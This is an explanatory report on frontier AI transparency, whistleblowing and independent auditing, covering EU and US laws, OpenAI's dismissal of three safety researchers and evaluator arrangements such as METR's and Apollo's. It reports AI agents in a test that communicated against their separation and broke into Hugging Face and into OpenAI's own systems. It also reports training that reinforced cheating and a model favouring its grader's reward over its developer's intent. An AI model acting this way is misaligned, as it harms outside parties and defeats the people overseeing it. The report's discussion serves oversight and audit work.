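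The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused but must still comply with the Act. The Act's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

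Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each such model before putting the model on the market. They publish only summaries, and only as far as that helps to assess or reduce the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the four risks signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation of people. California and New York leave out harmful manipulation. In the template, the developer also reassesses its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

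| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public sees | Framework and a report on each model | Framework and a report on each model | Summaries, where needed |
| Regulator also sees | Summaries of risk from internal use | Summaries of risk from internal use, and owners | Full framework and full model reports |
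| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit that category much more easily than any of California's categories, if the Act covers a company's internal tests.

So the European regulator sees the most information, though the European public may see the least. Since full reports could help attackers, that is a reasonable trade if the regulator uses what it sees. But outsiders then depend on the regulator's diligence, and that dependence can go badly, as it did with the scrolls. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no power of its own to question the developer, which the second part of the three-part test requires. Only the attorney general can go to court, and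 the penalties are small for these companies.

### Scoring what companies publish

Researchers have tried to provide the comparison between companies that developers' own reports lack. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and their models' effects on the world.

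Part of the fall may have come from the harder indicators and new companies that the index added in 2025. The index also counts disclosures but doesn't measure whether they are true. IBM's score shows that a company can be very open, but IBM doesn't build frontier models, so it has fewer secrets that a rival would want.

Whether companies keep their promises is a separate question from how open they are. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke the eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 into specific actions and looked for public evidence of each. The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

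A company with a zero may still guard its weights well, because good security is often not made public, but outsiders have no way to tell. That is a serious defect in a promise made to the public, and a confidential report to a regulator could fix it.

### Promises that their author can rewrite

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make some voluntary promises legally binding, because a large developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. The developer can still change the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

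Anthropic made the most important change of this kind in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed it not to train or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, which could have meant stopping while rivals went on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also thought some of the safeguards it might need were too demanding for one company to achieve alone. It replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals, and a separate set of measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

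Anthropic's reasoning is respectable. If a careful developer stops and careless ones don't, the same models may still be built, by less careful companies. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and people make pledges to pause in advance because they expect to be tempted later. A pledge that lapsed once it became hard to keep had given outsiders a false sense of security. A promise to pause if named competitors also paused, with outside verification, would have met Anthropic's objection without giving up the idea.

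Anthropic publicly records changes to its safety promises in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The goals it lists are "subject to change", and a dated log explains each change. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met a January 2027 deadline early by finishing an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. In May it had moved a security research deadline from 15 May to 30 September to put the staff on other security work. It also retired a goal on keeping Claude faithful to its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Part of that goal was a check on samples of training data, which Anthropic stopped running routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

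One entry, from July, is a "clarification" that loosens Anthropic's promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. The 90 days now start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the new text, whether inside the company or outside, so a revision could stay private for as long as Anthropic is only training with it. The change may be sensible, since drafts that never reach a working model hardly matter. Readers can find the change and judge it for themselves only because Anthropic logged it, but they can't make the company answer questions about it. Most developers keep no comparable log.

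In November 2026 critics used publicity instead. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pledge. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

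The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agreed on a criticism but probably not on a remedy. They made the criticism just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which gave investors a reason to read it. But critics could accuse Anthropic of abandoning a pledge to pause only because it had made one. If only companies that break promises get bad publicity, developers will learn to make fewer promises, which is a good argument for laws that require the same minimum promise from all of them.

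### Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, set out publicly what the companies want their models to do. Published rules help users tell whether a model is malfunctioning or following an instruction they dislike. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy, so users could complain that OpenAI was failing to meet its own standard, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The whole chain that Fung, Graham and Weil described seems to have worked in this case, partly because anyone could see the fault by typing a question. Users can't easily observe how a model behaves when it helps to train its successor.

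Some companies also ask people what the rules should be. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in several countries and adopted some of the changes they seemed to favour. Microsoft has also held a public consultation. Consultation lets outsiders object before a rule takes effect, but the company that wrote the draft decides which objections count. A court can strike down an American government agency's regulation if the agency fails to answer significant public comments on it, but no court has that power over Microsoft's rules for a chatbot.

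### What employees know

Everything described so far depends on the company telling the truth about itself, but its staff can contradict it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the markets, 7 per cent.

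Financial rewards encouraged employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. These lawsuits are common in healthcare because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds and 14 per cent of the others. But 82 per cent of the whistleblowers whom Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

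The study covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. Fraud is also easier to recognise than a badly run safety test, which may break no law. Still, the figures suggest that a system relying on auditors and a regulator would miss much of what employees know, and that employees need protection and a reason to take the risk of speaking up.

Staff at AI companies often have a financial reason to stay silent, because they own shares that a scandal would devalue. Until 2024, OpenAI added to this pressure with exit papers that asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and threatened the shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms in May, OpenAI apologised. It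 said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, and it released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024).

SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make contracts that block certain disclosures, or to retaliate against staff who make them. The protection has three limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.
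- The employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law.
- The information must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list.

Within those limits, the law protects employees strongly. An employee who sues only has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A judge deciding whether to suspend a dismissal must consider the chilling effect on other staff. Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

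Staff can avoid most of this risk by speaking together and revealing nothing secret. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Ordinary staff had little to fear because their bosses signed too, but the text had to be mild enough for the bosses to accept. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers.

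### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Much of the dispute concerns the "chain of thought", the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. Investigators had used these notes to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Balesni and Korbak had been urging the industry not to adopt designs that would let models reason while writing less down.

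On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used such a technique. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction, reports that OpenAI looked for the leaker and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had brought in to examine records of the attack. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

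The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's secrets and that nobody gave them written reasons. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove. All three believe the real reason was their outspokenness or their work with outside groups.

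OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the researchers described (statement printed in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It said it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it agreed with the researchers' parting recommendations to bring in outside assessors, keep models' reasoning readable and let staff talk openly with the wider safety field. The blogger thezvi points out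 in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it agreed.

Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and self-deleting messages remove evidence that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. But OpenAI has published none of its own evidence, and its exit agreements give people a reason to doubt it. The effect on other staff is the same either way. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

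Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and told the police before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own tests. But the conclusion holds for incidents with no victim outside the company, unless an employee discloses them.

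On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman what the three had shared and why it justified dismissal, with answers due by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that their letter also raised earlier warnings from two employees, who had told executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had replied that the tests had to move fast. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its answer to a previous letter. Only a congressional committee can compel an answer.

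A court could get further by looking at the researchers' complaints to their own superiors. The researchers say they leaked nothing, and METR isn't on SB 53's list of protected recipients anyway. But the law might protect their internal complaints if these described a specific danger and not just a worrying trend in model design. OpenAI would then have to prove its reasons to a judge, who could keep the model designs confidential.

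Lawsuits are a slow way to establish what staff may disclose. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced at about the time of the dismissals, partly does this for its own staff by instructing them to share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as model architectures. An employee who shares nothing in those categories then has a defence, and a company that dismisses someone for sharing too much has to be able to name the category.

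## Independent inspection

Outsiders can act on what staff tell them only if they are free to investigate it and publish the result. That freedom depends partly on who pays them. In many industries a company must have an independent auditor check its work, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors may therefore lose clients by reporting bad news and attract them by being known as lenient.

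### Who pays the inspector

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a court order from the 1990s, plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues described a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They let about half of them hire auditors as usual. For the other half they changed four things:

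- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the second team's.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59 per cent did. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that had failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives must have mattered more than the auditors' character.

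The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. An honest report also mattered to the plants because the regulator could close the worst offenders or cut off their electricity.

Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting and other services. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for everything else. Early the next year senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen also stopped Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from working on Enron matters after Enron complained about his objections.

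Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A jury convicted Andersen, its auditor, of obstructing justice by shredding documents, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then it was far too late to save the business. Andersen's partners in Houston depended heavily on Enron, while the whole firm shared the value of its reputation. This weakened the partners' incentive to audit honestly, even though the reputation was worth many times what Enron paid.

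The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a board to recheck samples of auditors' work. It also gave independent directors the choice of auditor, though companies still pay their own auditors.

A bank, by contrast, can't choose its government examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones year-round. Fees from all the banks it supervises fund the agency, so no single bank can punish it by leaving. Examiners can see any record, question any employee and order changes, which satisfies all three parts of the test.

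Examiners can still fail to use these powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, concluded that its own staff had been too slow to make the bank act. Examiners who spend years at the same bank may also come to see things as the bank does. This is one route to capture, in which an overseer serves those it oversees. American law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have examined.

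### How much an AI auditor needs to see

OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests show what a model can do at the time of testing, which is much less than an examiner learns about a bank. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors proposed something closer to bank examination in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They want outsiders with deep access to confidential information to check developers' safety claims and compare their practices with agreed standards.

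Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and take much of the company's information on trust. At levels 2 and 3, they have more access and time, examine more of the company, and take less on trust. At level 4, they check the company continuously and thoroughly enough to catch a developer that is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

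An audit's level measures the strength of the evidence, not how safe the company is. A customer would learn more from a developer badly failing a level 3 audit than from one passing at level 1.

Deep access creates a difficulty for both sides, even in a simple test. An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's servers lets the developer read them, and the developer could train its next model to pass. A developer that hands over the weights risks losing them. In August 2026 Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), reported a way round this, which it had tried with Google DeepMind and the privacy software group OpenMined. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the method, called double-blind because neither side sees the other's secrets:

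1. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. AVERI took its questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test that the industry group MLCommons keeps private.
2. Each side submitted the code it wanted to run. It could black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts could use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.
3. Both sides approved the code. The computer's hardware then issued an attestation, a signed statement of which code it had loaded, so that neither side could substitute something else.
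4. The questions and the model's weights went, both encrypted, into an enclave, a sealed part of a machine in Google's cloud. The machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read the memory inside.
5. The model answered the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.
6. AVERI gave Google a confidential report.

The trial had three gaps. First, AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would be neither inspected nor on the approved list, because rewriting Gemini's software entirely with open components would have taken too much work. Second, outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published version, because the process uses private keys. Third, Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google, which the system was meant to make unnecessary.

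The partners published no safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not whether Gemini is safe. The model also fitted on a single chip, while the largest models need many. Still, these look like engineering problems that a second attempt could reduce. The encryption should slow the computer by less than 5 per cent, according to Nvidia's measurements, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the method for its own private test of harmful content, which suggests that governments could use it for questions they don't want to reveal.

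### The review of the Hugging Face attack

A hidden test of a finished model gives little information about what unreleased models do inside the company. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a hacking test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI invited METR, which had tested its models before, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

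They agreed terms on 29 July. The investigators would answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid it and worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists what the terms left out:

- events before 26 June and after 13 July, although agents had been using forbidden message boards in training since May and went on to break into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
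- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether it belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs had worked.

So the review could establish what the agents did but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

Within those limits, the investigators obtained a lot of evidence. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in the data and OpenAI kept supplying more. They began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They also spoke to nine researchers at some length. But they couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said it had locked away. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it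 to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it.

METR took no money from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR could describe the terms of the review. OpenAI could remove any other confidential information from the report, and METR said the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. In June, by comparison, METR (2026) had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish a test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

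In a footnote to the August report, the investigators admitted that their wording and redactions were influenced by how developers might react. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, though they stood by their conclusions. Even an inspector who refuses payment needs access, which the developer can withhold as easily as a client can withhold a fee.

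OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune (2026). METR had not seen it beforehand. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found complex cheating becoming more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. This was perhaps the most important fact about the incident, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it. But it fell outside METR's scope, and no outsider could check it. Michael Chen, a science adviser to the California office that receives developers' incident reports, called for an outside investigation of this finding.

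Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their makers, had argued in July that such investigations should be routine. It worries that a model may start to scheme midway through training, pursuing its own aims while seeming to cooperate, and have learned to hide this by the end. Apollo has some evidence that models change a good deal during training. It examined successive versions of an experimental OpenAI model trained without safety measures. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version chose what its grader would reward over what its developer wanted 40 per cent of the time, and a late version did so 87 per cent of the time.

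Apollo wants access to these intermediate versions, to the training data, and to records of how the developer responded to warning signs. The records matter because a series of individually reasonable corrections can teach the model to look well behaved. Such a review can run alongside training without delaying a release. But evaluators would need large amounts of models' unedited reasoning, which a rival could use to copy the model. Apollo suggests keeping this material on machines the developer controls.

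### The September pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei promised in September that outside evaluators inside Anthropic would be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, two people familiar with negotiations over the details said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two people said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

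Meanwhile the White House had adopted the idea. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Technical controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems.
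2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). It was still a change of direction for an administration that had distrusted safety evaluators because many had links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor and no testing method.

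In December the six companies agreed that, by the end of the month, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

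The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, so the strength of this fourth layer depends on who chooses the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to decide every seat. A committee member there can be independent, in that they have no job or contract with the company, and still owe their seat to the person whose decisions the auditor is criticising.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

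An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly if it thinks a removal went too far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about Anthropic's systems and what the company understands.

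Not every evaluator gets these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it needs to build a working relationship with newcomers first. That is fair for the handling of secrets, but it gives newcomers a strong incentive to soften criticism in their first report.

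Accenture, a consulting company, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator on 18 September through its AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

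Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarizes this in French). Both work on site, but Anthropic chose its evaluators, can end the arrangement, and does not have to follow their recommendations.

Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show how redaction works. They came from an earlier project, separate from the embedded team, in which METR had Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI's help with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR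 had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's stated aim as keeping out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since helping rivals speed up would defeat the purpose of the review. But the redactions would also protect its commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement, just as a bank's depositors rely on an examiner whose files they don't see.

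METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so, though Anthropic could have ignored its findings. METR said that the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

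OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, about six weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been its main contact for METR's investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are well chosen but have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI gives them what it thinks each assessment needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data.

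Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke models into doing so, that models have not tried to do so during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run so far. Together, the assessments cover much of what OpenAI kept out of the August review.

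The other two assessors are Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is some evidence of its independence.

Under its terms, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's warning out of the report when no document supports it.

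| Arrangement | Access | Payment | Right to publish | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Any record and any employee | Fees from all supervised banks | Most findings stay confidential | Can order changes |
| METR at OpenAI, August | Data OpenAI supplied, over six days | None, but free use of models | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | None |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Close to an employee's, with three exclusions | None from Anthropic | Yes, and can dispute redactions publicly | None |
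| Accenture at Anthropic | Meant to be close to an employee's | Anthropic | Limited at first | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, records and staff | Bars staff with a financial interest in OpenAI from taking part | Yes, after redactions | None |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | One training run and its monitoring records | None, under METR's policy | Yes, after redactions | None |
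| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings | Resembles contract work, according to Mowshowitz | Some findings | None |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company decides | Each company | Not specified | None, but a board committee should get problems fixed |

AI differs most from banking in the last column. No embedded evaluator can halt work. An evaluator who finds something alarming can publish it, if the finding is not redacted, and hope that somebody with power reads it.

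### What evaluators want and what developers fear

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter on the minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The letter says that a frontier developer should not own or govern its evaluator, that the evaluator should not do other significant business with the developer, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also asks for broad access, independent control over findings and protection from retaliation. METR's own list of conditions includes private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

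Accenture doesn't meet the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Andersen was in much the same position at Enron, and the rule Congress made afterwards would probably forbid the combination if this were a financial audit. The condition about payment is also harder to meet than it sounds. Andersen's fee never formally depended on a favourable opinion, but Enron could have hired another auditor the following year.

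METR comes closer to the conditions because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. David Sacks and other critics object that it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The concern is reasonable in a small field where many people have worked together. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest from an evaluation, but that rule doesn't address friendships. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence of independence than any rule. Even so, an evaluator with different personal ties should check some of the same work.

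Developers have three reasons for limiting evaluators. Attackers could use some of the information, rivals could use much of it, and evaluators may work for more than one company. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators from working at two developers at once and having the developer's employees watch them work. Watching them would make private interviews impossible. Anthropic addressed the same worry better by keeping the embedded METR team's work from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

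The hardest question is how much evaluators should know about a model's design. Anthropic withholds design details from METR by default because a leak would help competitors, though it says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when they really matter. Some design choices directly affect safety, such as one that lets a model reason without writing its reasoning down, and evaluators can't ask to examine a choice they don't know about. Developers could at least tell them, without technical details, whenever a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

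Pooled funding would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Brundage has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free use of their models. A levy of 0.1 per cent on large developers' revenue would raise about $65 million a year from Anthropic alone, far more than METR's review of the Hugging Face attack can have cost. An agency outside the companies could then assign evaluators and pay a second team to repeat part of their work.

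Gujarat's system would only partly transfer to AI. Hundreds of people can measure smoke from a chimney, but very few can investigate a training run, so a random draw might always be between METR and Apollo. Two competent teams might also disagree more about whether a model is scheming than about a smoke reading. But repeat checks suit some AI tests. A second team could run hidden questions in an enclave, or search the same records with a different company's model.

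### Laws that require an audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require audits of frontier AI developers. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish a summary, as MINT Research reports. California uses the same revenue threshold for large developers. The public will see far less than the auditor does, but these developers will no longer be able to choose whether to be audited in a given year.

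A compliance audit is only as demanding as the rules it checks. Where the law requires developers to write and follow their own safety framework, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its framework without judging whether the framework is any good. METR goes further in its reviews of Anthropic by assessing whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion.

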